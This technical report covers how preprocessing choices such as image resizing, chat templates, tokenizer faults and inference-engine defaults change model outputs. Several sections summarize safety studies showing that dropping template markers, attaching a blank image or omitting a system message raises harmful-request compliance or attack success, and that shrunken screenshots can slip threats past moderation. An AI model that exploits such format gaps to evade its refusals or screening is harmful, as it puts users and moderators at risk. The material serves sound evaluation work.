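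A programmer who knows that images are shrunk can still get the scale wrong. Older Claude models reduce a 1,920 by 1,080 image to 1,456 by 819, but a programmer who looks only at the limit of 1,568 pixels on the longer side would expect 1,568 by 882. For a button in the middle of the screen, at x = 960, the model would return x = 728. Multiplying that by 1,920/1,568 gives 891, so the click would land 69 pixels too far left, which could easily be on the neighboring button.

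High-density displays can cause the opposite error. On many Macs, a screenshot has twice as many pixels on each side as the coordinate system for the mouse. If the application doesn't halve the model's coordinates, some clicks fall outside the screen. In *How are the computer use API coordinates calculated?*, Emile reported a click from an OpenAI model beyond the right edge of the browser window and asked whether the coordinates needed further conversion. The report does not establish the cause, but an out-of-bounds click like this is easy to notice.

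According to Google's *Computer use*, Gemini returns positions on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, so they don't depend on the screenshot's size. The button at (1,200, 800) becomes about (469, 556), and the application multiplies these numbers by 2.56 and 1.44. But the application still has to know the real size of the screen. Orgo, which provides computers for agents to operate, describes code written for a 1,024 by 768 screen that runs on a 1,280 by 720 one. Every click lands 20% too far left, and the software reports no error. Code that expects pixels would also fail if someone replaced Claude with Gemini, because it would click at (469, 556).

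The newest version of Anthropic's computer-use tool rejects oversized screenshots instead of shrinking them, and developers can request an error instead of automatic shrinking for other images. This prevents silent changes on the server, but an application that shrinks screenshots itself must still convert the coordinates. OpenAI recommends the "original" detail setting for operating computers, advises against "high" and "low", and tells developers who shrink screenshots to map the coordinates back.

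An application can also avoid coordinates. OpenAI suggests tools that let the model select a button by its identity in the web page's code. One of OpenAI's sample programs uses coordinates, but checks before each click that the position is inside the one control the task requires. If a scaling mistake put the position outside that control, the task would stop before anything else was clicked.

Correct scaling does not restore lost detail. A checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 3,840-pixel-wide screen is about 5 pixels wide after the application reduces the screenshot to a width of 1,280 pixels. Anthropic therefore offers a zoom action that shows part of the screen at full resolution. In the company's tests, the choice of resizing algorithm did not affect clicking, but the small classifiers in *SysNoise* lost accuracy with some methods. These results don't contradict each other because the tests used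 different models, tasks and algorithms.

### A robustness test erased by preprocessing

Resizing can also hide a weakness from testers. Vankadaru and DuTell studied how vision-language models respond to pictures that contradict learned associations. For example, when a picture shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, the models often call the bird a parrot. The researchers measured how much blurring such pictures or adding noise reduced the chance of an answer based on the picture.

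They fitted the formula

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a ln τ − bπ + c

where P is the probability that the model answers from the picture, τ measures how clear the picture is, and π measures how strongly the model expects the other answer when it has no picture. The weight a shows how much clarity matters. For blur, τ = 1/(1 + σ²), where σ is the width of the blur in pixels.

Three of the models shrink every picture to 336 or 224 pixels. When the researchers degraded the pictures before they were shrunk, the weights for these models were 0.06, 0.07 and −0.01, so clarity seemed hardly to matter. When they applied the same levels of blur and noise after shrinking, the weights rose to 0.31, 0.31 and 0.33. By the formula, a 3-pixel blur gives a τ of 0.1, which lowers the odds of an answer based on the picture by about half with a weight of 0.31, but by only 13% with a weight of 0.06.

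The difference comes from resizing. Shrinking a photo from 2,016 pixels wide to 336 averages each 6-by-6 block of pixels into one. A blur of 3 pixels shrinks to half a pixel, which is barely noticeable. Random noise with a standard deviation of 20 falls to 20/√36, or about 3.3, because most of the errors in each block cancel out.

A model can therefore pass a robustness test because preprocessing removed the damage before the image reached it. The result is valid for a service that receives large photos and shrinks them in the same way, but not for small pictures with the same blur, such as thumbnails or cropped faces, because they are shrunk little or not at all and the blur remains. Vankadaru and DuTell recommend stating the amount of blur or noise in pixels of the model's input, which would let readers compare such tests.

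Llama 3.2, which uses tiles, and Emu3, which limits the total pixels, showed the same pattern. Clearer pictures also made three recent hosted models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, more likely to answer from the picture, so sensitivity to image quality is not limited to small open models. However, clarity and expectation together explained only 3 to 10% of the variation in the open models' answers, and most of the variation came from differences between individual pictures. The experiment did not test refusals.

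### A blank image can change refusals

A blank image can affect whether a model refuses a request. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent 17 open models 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones. They sent each request once as text alone and once with a plain white image of 1,024 by 768 pixels. Five of the models have a reasoning mode that can be turned on or off, which made 22 settings in total.

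They summarized the results as a refusal threshold. If H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones, the threshold is

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A lower threshold means more refusals. With text alone, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 90.1% of the harmful requests and 40.0% of the harmless ones, so c = −½ (1.29 − 0.25) = −0.52. With the white image it refused 96.8% and 74.1%, so c = −½ (1.85 + 0.65) = −1.25. Zhang and colleagues report this as a shift of +0.73, with a plus sign for more refusals.

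| Model | Harmless requests refused: text → blank image | Harmful requests refused: text → blank image | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0% → 74.1% | 90.1% → 96.8% | +0.73 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5% → 15.6% | 76.9% → 92.5% | +0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning on | 40.9% → 45.3% | 92.7% → 91.6% | +0.03 (unclear) |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.6% → 4.2% | 48.2% → 23.8% | −0.29 |
| LLaVA-1.5 "Clean" | 20.9% → 4.8% | 61.8% → 29.3% | −0.85 |
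| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning on | 22.9% → 3.0% | 90.7% → 71.0% | −0.95 |

The threshold clearly shifted in 17 of the 22 settings, toward more refusals in 10 and fewer in 7. Of these 17 shifts, 16 remained clear after a stricter correction for the number of comparisons. In all 14 settings where refusal rates clearly changed for both kinds of request, they changed in the same direction. The image mostly made models stricter or more lenient overall, much as the scanner upgrade in Aberdeen raised the detector's recall rate.

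A developer who tests refusals with text alone could get the wrong refusal rate for an app that attaches a screenshot to every message. If every answer other than a refusal counts as compliance, the white image would raise the attack success rate for LLaVA-1.5 "Clean" from 38.2% to 70.7%. But the effect may be smaller in the best current models. Among the standard Qwen3-VL models, the shift was +0.73 for the smallest and +0.09 for the largest. The study included no hosted models.

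The size of the image mattered much less than its presence. A second run tested 17 of the settings with smaller, larger and multiple blank images, which the models converted into 194 to 4,160 tokens. In the 15 settings with a clear shift in the first run, the shift did not change direction in any of the 54 comparisons. In 11 of the 12 settings where an image smaller than the standard one was possible, the smaller image produced at least 77% of the standard shift.

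This is evidence against a strong effect of resizing on refusals, at least when the image is irrelevant to the request. But the amount of image input clearly changed the size of the shift in 6 of the 15 settings. For MiMo-VL with reasoning off, the shift grew from −0.74 with the smallest image to −1.22 with the largest, a difference of 0.48, which is as large as the whole effect of the white image on some other models.

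### Does the text or the image decide?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* that refusal depends "primarily on the text query, not the image". Zhang and colleagues call this incorrect, but the two sets of results conflict less than that suggests. In the earlier study, most models refused about 90% or more of the directly harmful requests without an image, and at most 6.1% of the safe ones. That gap is much larger than any effect of a blank image, so the text did matter most.

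When a model already refuses nearly every harmful request, an image can't raise its refusal rate much further. Zhang and colleagues used harmless requests that sound risky, so more of them are close to the threshold for refusal, where a small effect can change the answer. Both studies tested Qwen3-VL-2B and found that it refused more often with a blank image. In the study by Li and colleagues, its refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 85.6% to 95.6%.

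Li and colleagues also scaled every image to 1,024 pixels on its longer side before the models' own processing, to make the number of tokens more comparable between models. This reduces a phone photo of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 1,024 by 768, about a fifteenth of the original pixels. A live service may not have this step, so the same model could receive much more detail there, up to its own limit.

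Whether that detail affects safety probably depends on where the harmful content is. A blank image has no detail to lose, but a harmful request can also be written in a picture. Li and colleagues compared harmful pictures with images containing harmful text, pairing each with a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity shown. InternVL3.5-8B refused 57.8% of the time with harmful pictures and 89.2% with harmful text, while GLM-4.1V-9B refused 10.4% and 61.7% of the time. The researchers conclude that refusals depend largely on the text a model can read in an image.

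If so, shrinking the image could make the writing illegible and prevent some refusals. But a model that can't read a harmful request also can't carry it out, so fewer refusals would not necessarily mean more harmful answers. The risk may be greater in screening, where the model only has to recognize prohibited content. A moderation model that can't read a threat in a shrunken screenshot might approve the image, and people who open the original could still read the threat.

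A model may also overlook a small weapon in a reduced image, though the evidence for this is indirect. Vankadaru and DuTell cut out the unexpected object in a picture and pasted it back at half its size. The odds of a model giving the answer the picture supported, rather than the expected one, fell by roughly 45 to 66% on the four models they tested. However, they did not shrink the rest of the picture, and the objects were not harmful.

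Compression could have similar effects. Anthropic warns that heavy JPEG compression can make text hard to read and that repeated compression is especially damaging, which is a realistic problem for images that people save and repost. Neither refusal study measured this. Zhang and colleagues varied the size of blank images only, and Li and colleagues scaled all their images to the same length. A direct test would send the same harmful pictures at several sizes and compression levels and count the refusals and harmful answers.

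## Chat templates and tokenizers in refusal tests

Preprocessing differences can affect safety for text as well as for images and sound. In some experiments, leaving out the chat template's markers, which show who is speaking, made models comply with two or three times as many harmful requests.

### From typed message to token numbers

The two ways of storing "é" show how identical-looking messages can end up as different tokens. The first row gives the numbers in Unicode, the standard that assigns one to every character:

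| | One character | "e" plus an accent |
|---|---|---|
| Unicode numbers | 233 | 101, 769 |
| Bytes in a text file (UTF-8) | 195, 169 | 101, 204, 129 |
| Possible tokens for "café" | "café" | "cafe", accent |

Unicode can encode an accented letter such as é as a single character or as a pair, the plain letter followed by a combining accent. Many tokenizers build their vocabulary from byte sequences that are frequent in a large collection of text, so a common word may get its own token in its usual encoding but be split into several tokens in the rarer one. Unicode normalization removes this difference only if the test software and the live service both normalize text to the same form, such as NFC, which uses the single character, or NFD, which uses the pair.

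The chat template comes next. Suppose a user writes "Hello, how are you?" and the assistant replies that it is doing great. Hugging Face formats a conversation like this for Mistral-7B-Instruct, from the French company Mistral AI, and for Zephyr-7B. Both are chat versions of the same base model, but their developers trained them with different markers:

| Position | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B |
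|---|---|---|
| Before the user's message | Marker that opens an instruction | Marker that names the user |
| After the user's message | Marker that closes the instruction | End-of-sequence token |
| Before the assistant's reply | Nothing | Marker that names the assistant |
| After the assistant's reply | End-of-sequence token | End-of-sequence token |

If a program sends the Mistral model a message in Zephyr's format, two unfamiliar strings replace the instruction markers. The end-of-sequence token also comes right after the user's words, although in the Mistral model's own format it follows only a finished reply. The program still runs, and in a 2023 post that introduced stored templates, Hugging Face called using the wrong format a "silent error" and warned that it usually makes a model perform much worse. Until then, the company's software had applied one built-in format to every Llama-type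 model, whatever format its developers had used in training.

The tokenizer then turns the formatted text into numbers. Mistral AI's *Demystifying Mistral's Instruct Tokenization & Chat Templates* explains that the company's later models have special tokens for the instruction markers, numbered 3 and 4. The BOS token is number 1, so the model receives 1, 3, the numbers for the user's words and 4, and then begins its reply. In the first Mistral models, the instruction markers had no numbers of their own, and the tokenizer split them up like ordinary words.

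The spaces in a chat template can affect a model's responses. Mistral AI's *Tokenization* lists three formats with the same visible markers but different spacing. The oldest has a space on both sides of the user's message, the next has one only before it, and the newest has none. The older tokenizers add a space to the front of any text they encode, so a programmer who writes the format by hand can easily include one space too many or too few. Users of the first Mistral models noticed inconsistencies in the templates and got better results after adjusting the spaces.

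### Why refusal may depend on the format

To teach a model to refuse, developers train it on harmful requests paired with suitable answers. In a common method, training increases

log P(y | T(x))

where x is the request, y is the desired answer and T is the chat template. This directly affects how the model responds to T(x), the request in its usual format. It affects the response to T′(x), the same request in another format, only to the extent that the model generalizes. Often it does, but nothing guarantees it.

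A language model still works by continuing text. Without the chat template markers, a request for instructions may look like the title of a web page, and the most likely continuation is the instructions. With the markers, the most likely continuation is what the assistant said in training, which for a harmful request was usually a refusal. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments below measured how often models complied and mostly did not test why.

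A broken format can also make a model look safer than it is. Hugging Face warns that if the template doesn't open the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Many refusal tests count a response as compliance only if it contains useful harmful content, so a model that rambles gets the same score as one that refuses.

People can deliberately exploit format changes, and *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) found that some defenses are much less effective when the template changes.

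### SORRY-Bench's comparison of settings

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early measurement of the effect of leaving out the markers. The benchmark consists of 440 unsafe requests, ten for each of 44 topics, and a separate model judges whether each answer helps with the request. The researchers tested five models with the correct template and again after removing its special tokens. They also tried two system prompts, which are instructions a developer places before the conversation. One asked the model to be safe and helpful, and the other asked it only to be helpful.

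| Model | Correct template | Special tokens removed | "Safe" system prompt | "Helpful" system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14% | 44% | 2% | 10% |
| Llama-2-70B | 12% | 28% | 4% | 7% |
| Gemma-7B | 18% | 26% | 11% | 15% |
| Llama-3-8B | 22% | 22% | 9% | 11% |
| Llama-3-70B | 35% | 33% | 19% | 34% |

The percentages are attack success rates. Without the tokens, Llama-2-7B complied with about 130 more of the 440 requests. Repeated runs gave similar results, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Gemma's increase was smaller, at 8 percentage points, but still larger than the 3-point change from switching off random sampling.

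The order of the models changed too. With the correct template, Llama-2-7B complied least often of the three smaller models, followed by Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B. Without the special tokens, the order reversed, although the gap between Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B was small. Someone choosing between these models based on a test without the template could have picked the one that complied most in normal use.

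It is easy to test a model without its chat template by mistake, because some test programs apply the template only on request. This makes the model look worse than it is, which may lead to unnecessary work but doesn't put users at risk. Testing with the template and deploying without it is more dangerous. A developer who tests Llama-2-7B correctly would measure a rate of 14%, but a service that omits the template could have a rate of about 44%.

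The Llama-3 models were robust to this change on average. Xie and colleagues did not report a disagreement rate, so the 22% in both columns could include different requests. They also removed the markers rather than replacing them with another model's. Their benchmark includes 20 ways of rewriting the requests, including misspellings and a French translation, but none changes only how accents are encoded.

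### Removing the template piece by piece

Two years later, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, tested three newer but small models. They mainly studied distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The students were existing chat models that could already refuse harmful requests. The researchers trained them further on about 11,000 harmless instructions and answers, formatted either with the chat template or as plain text under headings such as "Instruction" and "Response".

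They then tested the original and distilled models on 1,600 harmful requests from HarmBench, another benchmark, in five formats. The table shows attack success rates in percent. "Boundary tokens" mark the start of the sequence and the end of each turn, and "role markers" show whether the user or the assistant is speaking.

| Model | Full chat template | No boundary tokens | No role markers | Plain headings | Request alone |
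|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-3B**, original | 12.2 | 16.4 | 22.3 | 35.4 | 35.7 |
| Distilled with plain headings | 29.8 | 17.5 | 22.5 | 33.3 | 28.2 |
| Distilled with chat template | 39.8 | 25.8 | 24.8 | 42.6 | 39.8 |
| **Gemma-2-2B**, original | 11.6 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 14.5 |
| Distilled with plain headings | 14.3 | 19.0 | 22.9 | 34.8 | 16.1 |
| Distilled with chat template | 19.6 | 23.4 | 26.0 | 27.6 | 17.0 |
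| **Qwen-2.5-3B**, original | 17.7 | 32.4 | 48.8 | 33.9 | 32.1 |
| Distilled with plain headings | 17.8 | 36.2 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 31.9 |
| Distilled with chat template | 30.8 | 38.4 | 45.8 | 38.6 | 32.8 |

For the original models, every departure from the full template raised the attack success rate, by 3 to 31 points. Llama-3.2-3B's rate nearly tripled when it received the request alone, so the robustness that Xie and colleagues found in two Llama-3 models doesn't extend to every later model in the family. The two studies used different requests, but these don't fully explain the different results, because Llama-3.2-3B's rate also rose on SORRY-Bench's own requests, from 26.7% with the chat template to 35.2% with plain headings.

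A partly correct template was sometimes worse than none. The original Qwen model complied with 48.8% of the requests when its template lacked role markers, compared with 32.1% when it received no template. Fixing part of a template therefore may not bring a model closer to its tested behavior.

The wrong format can also hide damage from further training. When tested with the full template, Qwen's rate rose from 17.7% to 30.8% after distillation in chat format. A tester who sent the requests without a template would have measured 32.1% before and 32.8% after, and might have concluded that the training was harmless. For Llama, the same mistake would have reduced the measured increase from nearly 28 percentage points to about 4.

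The Llama results are less regular than the others. Both distilled versions complied less often without the boundary tokens than with the full template. The 29.8% figure for the version trained with plain headings also looks unusual, because two other ways of distilling the model with the same headings gave about 12.5%. The general pattern for the original models is more convincing than any single figure for a distilled model.

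### The template used in training

When the test used the full chat template, the students trained in chat format complied more often than those trained with plain headings, for all three models and on all four safety benchmarks. The effect was largest in Gemma. On SORRY-Bench, the original model complied with 16.0% of requests, the version trained with plain headings with 19.2%, and the version trained in chat format with 51.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples in chat format raised compliance to 53.2%, so the problem is not specific to distillation.

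Budathoki and colleagues suggest that the role markers become linked to refusal during safety training, and that thousands of harmless chats in the same format weaken the link. To look for signs of this inside the models, they calculated a "refusal direction":

r = (h̄₁ − h̄₂) / ‖h̄₁ − h̄₂‖

Here h̄₁ and h̄₂ are a layer's average internal activity for harmful and harmless requests, respectively. The cosine similarity between the direction before and after distillation is 1 if the direction has not changed. It was between 0.97 and 0.99 for student models trained with plain headings and between 0.53 and 0.75 for those trained in chat format.

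This is evidence that training in chat format changes how a model separates harmful from harmless requests. It does not directly explain why an unchanged model refuses less when its template is missing, because the researchers used the normal chat template for all these measurements. They also deleted the direction and tested each model on 40 requests. Compliance rose sharply in Gemma and Qwen but fell from 35% to 20% in Llama. They attribute the fall to broken output, since nine of Llama's 40 answers had become repetitive or off-topic and the judge counted such answers as safe.

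They also call the student's template the main cause of the damage, but their own control experiment makes this doubtful. Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench was 18.3% when only the student used the chat template, 16.9% when only the teacher did, and 51.4% when both did. The student may learn less, good or bad, from a teacher that sees a different format.

The researchers suggest training with plain headings and deploying with the chat template. This preserved more of the original refusals but made it even more important to use the correct template at deployment. On SORRY-Bench, students trained this way and then tested with plain headings complied with 50.6% of requests for Llama, 41.0% for Gemma and 57.7% for Qwen. With the chat template, the figures were 27.4%, 19.2% and 34.9%. The method also improved the students' ordinary answers less than training in chat format did, so developers have a reason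 not to use it.

All of these models have 3 billion parameters or fewer. Xie and colleagues found a smaller increase in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 than in the 7-billion-parameter version, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The results are a good reason to check the template of any openly released model, but they are weak evidence about the largest current models.

### Settings that papers leave out

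Researchers can hardly compare refusal rates without knowing which template each test used. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a critique first released in 2025, that safety evaluations often omit such details. They demonstrated the problem on Llama-3.1-8B with 100 harmful requests and GCG, an automated attack that keeps altering a prompt until the model complies or the attempts run out. Each row below changes one setting to a value another researcher might reasonably have chosen.

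| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Reference: Meta's template and system message, strict token filter, 16-bit weights | 77% |
| Hugging Face's default template | 85% |
| Looser filter for impossible token sequences | 78% |
| Non-English characters and symbols allowed | 73% |
| 8-bit weights | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

The token filter limits the attack to token sequences that a user could produce by typing. Without it, a test might report successes that nobody could reproduce through a chat window.

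The templates in the first two rows are both meant for this model, yet their results differ by 8 points. With only 100 requests, an observed rate of 77% is compatible with a true rate of about 68% to 85%. Using the same requests in every row makes the comparison somewhat more precise than that range implies, but the smaller differences could still be partly chance. Beyer and colleagues urge researchers to report this kind of uncertainty.

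The 30-point drop without a system message is too large to dismiss. It is also the opposite of what Xie and colleagues found, since their models complied less often with a system prompt. The two tests used different models, different system prompts and, above all, different kinds of requests, which were plain in one test and optimized by an attack in the other. A correction factor from one kind of test, such as "add ten points if the system prompt is missing", would therefore be misleading in the other.

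A second experiment measured the effect of leaving out a single token. Llama-2-7B begins every reply with a token for a blank space, but its tokenizer doesn't automatically add this token to the reply that the attack is trying to produce. The attack succeeded on 63% of requests when the test program left the token out, and on 91% when the program included it. The omission made the same model look much safer. The software that turns tokens back into text often removes such blanks, so a tester who reads the model's answers on a screen won't notice the mistake. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing the tokens themselves.

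These figures measure resistance to an attack rather than responses to ordinary users, so they can't be compared with the rates in the earlier tables. But they show that two careful teams could publish different numbers for the same model without either making an obvious error.

### Faults in released tokenizers

Researchers introduced the mismatches described so far on purpose, but similar ones have also appeared in released software. Mistral AI's *Fixing Mistral-Common vs Hugging Face Tokenizer Mismatch* reports that the tokenizer file for Mistral-Small-3.1, a model with 24 billion parameters, contained the wrong pattern for splitting text into word-like pieces.

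The company's example is the word "The" in single quotation marks. The correct tokenizer produces the numbers 1, 1039, 1784 and 1039, which stand for the beginning of the sequence, a quotation mark, "The" and another quotation mark. The faulty version produced 1, 1039, 1084, 1268 and 1039, because it split the word into "T" and "he". The wrong pattern's rule for English contractions such as "don't" also matches an apostrophe followed by a capital T.

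The correct pattern also allows separately stored accents inside a word, whereas the faulty one allows only letters. The faulty pattern therefore splits "cafés" after the "e" if the accent is a separate character, but keeps the word whole if "é" is a single character. Together, a missing normalization step and a wrong splitting pattern can change tokens that neither fault would change alone.

Mistral AI found a difference in less than 1% of tokens but did not report whether the fault changed any refusals. If harmful requests resemble the text the company checked, a 25-token request would contain fewer than 0.25 affected tokens on average, so at least three quarters of such requests would reach the model unchanged. Among the rest, a split "The" seems much less likely to affect a refusal than a missing chat template, since the model still receives every letter and all the usual markers. Requests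 that contain quotations, computer code or separately stored accents could be affected more often.

The difference can be larger for unusual text. In the forum thread *use_fast=False tokenizer broken*, a user compared two versions of the tokenizer for another Mistral model, Mistral-Nemo. One version split a string of words joined by periods into 4 tokens, while the other, which still had an old splitting pattern, split it into 11. The user had built the string from rare tokens, so this example doesn't show how often the two versions differ.

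A correct file alone does not repair such a fault. NewReleases' *pypi transformers 4.57.2* lists a November 2025 fix for some Mistral tokenizers in Hugging Face's Transformers library. NewReleases' *pypi transformers 5.12.1* lists a June 2026 correction to how the library chooses the Mistral tokenizer. Between these releases, the library's warning about the fault also appeared for other companies' models. One user who was loading a Llama tokenizer repeatedly received the warning, which advised turning on the Mistral fix. Following that advice could have made the tokenizer split text in a way the Llama model was never trained on.

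Users also replace official templates deliberately. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates* offers a substitute for the official templates of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.8 models, intended to fix formatting errors and stop agents from stalling. The substitute may well work better, but refusal rates measured with the official templates may not apply to models that use it.

The official version also doesn't always match what a model was trained on. According to Mistral AI, anyone who fine-tuned Mistral-Small-3.1 with the faulty tokenizer file trained on the wrong tokens, although the model should gradually adapt to them. Installing the corrected tokenizer would then change the model's inputs again, so the results of a refusal test run before the update would apply to a slightly different system.

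## The same language model on different inference engines

Two servers running the same model can give different answers to the same correctly formatted prompt. Some inference engines add tokens to the prompt, some adjust the model's output before picking the next token, and engines also differ in how they round arithmetic. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) counted 200 engines and hosted services in January 2026 and measured how much the choice among five popular engines matters.

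### Five engines and a reference

The researchers compared vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama with a reference, Hugging Face's Transformers library. They used five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Two are reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. One of the two, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its much larger R1.

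All the engines ran the same 16-bit weights on the same type of graphics processor, handled one request at a time and always picked the most likely next token. The researchers applied each model's chat template themselves, so every engine received the same formatted text. They averaged the results of 12 runs. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst scores.

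| Model | Math (GSM8K) | Science (GPQA) | Facts (SimpleQA) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.38 | 4.08 | 0.40 | 3.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.24 | 3.54 | 0.83 | 5.14 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.09 | 5.30 | 0.38 | 2.57 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 16.60 | 8.59 | 1.00 | 5.71 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.38 | 3.45 | 1.37 | 5.71 |

Half of the 20 gaps are below 3.2 points, and only three are above 6. The science test has 198 questions, so Qwen3 4B's gap of 4.08 points on it is about eight questions.

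The largest gap, 16.60 points, was for the distilled DeepSeek model on GSM8K, whose test set has 1,319 school math problems. The model's accuracy was 61.87% with Ollama, 73.54% with LMDeploy, and between 78.24% and 78.47% with the other three engines and the reference. Llama's accuracy was 74.30% with Ollama and between 83.85% and 84.53% with the other engines and the reference. The two largest gaps in the table come mostly from Ollama. The distilled model's gap was similar on a different graphics processor (17.2 points) and with random sampling instead of always picking the most likely token (16.3 points).

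In 19 of 20 combinations of engine and test, the five models ranked in the same order as with the reference. The exception was a near tie in science, where Qwen3 4B beat the distilled model by 2.5 points with the reference but lost by 0.5 with LMDeploy.

Changes in average accuracy understate how often individual answers changed. For the distilled model, Ollama's final answer differed from the reference's on 27.37% of the math problems, or more than 360 problems. Since accuracy fell by 16.60 points, answers can have changed from wrong to right on at most about 5.4% of the problems. In the remaining disagreements, a right answer became wrong or a wrong answer was replaced by another wrong one.

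### An extra token and a repetition penalty

Pape and colleagues changed one setting at a time to find the causes. They found that Ollama added a BOS token to the start of the prompt and LMDeploy did the same for the distilled DeepSeek model. The researchers had already applied templates that normally include this token for the affected models, so these models presumably received it twice.

This mistake is easy to make. In a Hugging Face thread about the doubled token, a user printed the token IDs that reached a Llama model and found that they began 128000, 128000, 128006, where 128000 is the BOS token. Someone replied that the duplicate didn't seem to affect quality much, but the math results contradict this for at least some models. Llama.cpp prints a warning when the token is doubled, but a user who posted the warning in the thread *about bos token* could not work out the cause.

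Hugging Face recommends formatting and tokenizing a conversation in one step, which avoids adding special tokens twice. A programmer who does the steps separately should configure the tokenizer not to add special tokens, but an inference engine may still add its own.

The duplicate BOS token may not affect people who use Ollama in the ordinary way, by sending it plain messages. The template for Llama 3.2 in Ollama's *Modelfile Reference* contains no BOS token, so a token added by the engine would be the only one. The error arises when a developer formats the prompt elsewhere and Ollama then treats it as unformatted. Because the researchers formatted all prompts themselves, the study did not test Ollama's own templates. These have to be translated from Hugging Face's, which use a different syntax, and translation errors could be another difference between the engines.

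Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1 by default, which makes the model less likely to reuse recent tokens. In the usual form of this penalty, the engine changes the score z of any token that has appeared recently:

z′ = z / 1.1 if z is positive, and z′ = 1.1 × z if z is negative.

Suppose a calculation requires the model to copy the digit 7 from the previous line. The model gives "7" a score of 20 and "8" a score of 18.5. Because 7 has just appeared, the repetition penalty lowers its score to 18.18, so the engine writes 8. The penalty can improve an essay, but it causes errors in math, where a solution has to repeat numbers from line to line.

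The table shows how much each correction improved Ollama's accuracy on the math problems.

| Ollama setting | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 74.30% | 61.87% |
| Without the extra BOS token | 82.64% (+8.34) | 69.22% (+7.35) |
| Without the repetition penalty | 75.97% (+1.67) | 73.54% (+11.67) |
| Reference (Transformers) | 84.23% | 78.47% |

The extra token caused most of Llama's loss in accuracy, and the penalty caused more of the distilled model's. Neither lowered Qwen3 4B's accuracy. Its template has no BOS token, and it scored 90.75% with and without the penalty, although some individual answers changed.

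On the science questions, the same corrections raised accuracy by 1.5 to 4.6 points. Three of the four gains were smaller than in math, but switching off the penalty raised Llama's accuracy by 2.02 points, slightly more than in math. Removing the extra token from LMDeploy improved the distilled model's math accuracy by 4.70 points but did not change its science accuracy. The size of the effect on one test is therefore a poor predictor of its size on another.

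### Why the gains don't add up

The two gains for the distilled model add up to 19.02 points, which would bring Ollama's accuracy to 80.89%. This is higher than the reference's 78.47%, so making both corrections together would probably improve accuracy by less than 19.02 points.

The researchers tested each correction while the other fault was still present, so a problem that either correction alone can fix counts toward both gains. Suppose that removing the token fixes problems 1 to 4, and switching off the penalty fixes problems 3 to 8. The gains add to ten, but they cover only eight different problems. Other problems might need both corrections, and a correction can also turn some right answers into wrong ones. So the combined gain could be smaller or larger than the sum, and only a test with both corrections could measure it.

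LMDeploy added the extra token but had no such penalty, and its accuracy was 73.54%, exactly what Ollama achieved with the penalty switched off. Removing the token raised LMDeploy's accuracy to 78.24%, the same as that of llama.cpp and SGLang. Fixing both faults in Ollama would therefore probably bring its accuracy to about 78% as well. If so, the token lowers accuracy by about 5 points without the penalty and about 7 with it.

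The two faults also need different checks. The extra token is a preprocessing error because it changes the model's input, so comparing token IDs would reveal it. The penalty changes only how the engine chooses from the model's output, so two engines could receive identical tokens and still generate different text.

### Small rounding differences

Correcting these defaults doesn't make the engines identical, because rounding differences remain. The 16-bit format used in the study has no number between 2,048 and 2,050, and it rounds 2,049 down to 2,048. The order of addition therefore matters:

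(2,048 + 1) + 1 = 2,048, but 2,048 + (1 + 1) = 2,050.

A language model does billions of such calculations for each token, and engines arrange them differently to save time. Llama.cpp and Ollama, for example, keep intermediate sums in a more precise 32-bit format. When two tokens have exactly the same score, the reference picks the one with the lower token number, whereas LMDeploy may pick either, depending on which part of a parallel calculation finishes first.

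Pape and colleagues traced these differences through the models' layers and found that small errors accumulated from one layer to the next, with no single layer responsible. The accumulated error usually changes the selected token only if two tokens have nearly equal scores.

The researchers also switched individual optimizations on and off. This raised or lowered accuracy on the math problems by at most 1.06 points. On the science questions, the largest change was 3.54 points, or seven questions. For the distilled model on Ollama, switching off an optimization called prefix caching helped more on this test than fixing either of the two faults, probably because a few changed answers have a large effect on a test with only 198 questions.

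### Different words, same result

Verma tested a smaller change by replacing only the attention backend inside one engine, vLLM. The two backends, FlashAttention and FlashInfer, perform the same mathematical operation but organize the arithmetic differently. Switching between them changed the generated text on 55.1% of 256 math problems for Qwen3-8B, 43.0% for Mistral-7B and 39.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. When Qwen3-8B ran repeatedly with the same backend, only 0.86% of its texts changed, so the switch caused nearly all of the difference.

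Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 90.2% with FlashAttention and 92.6% with FlashInfer. The difference is about six problems, which is too few to show that one backend is better. More than half of the solutions were worded differently, but most of those presumably reached the same final answer.

In a related experiment, Verma tested prefix caching, which saves time by reusing calculations when several prompts begin with the same text. It changed the text of 46.9% of Qwen3-8B's answers, but only 1.5% of all answers went from right to wrong, and about 1.4% went from wrong to right.

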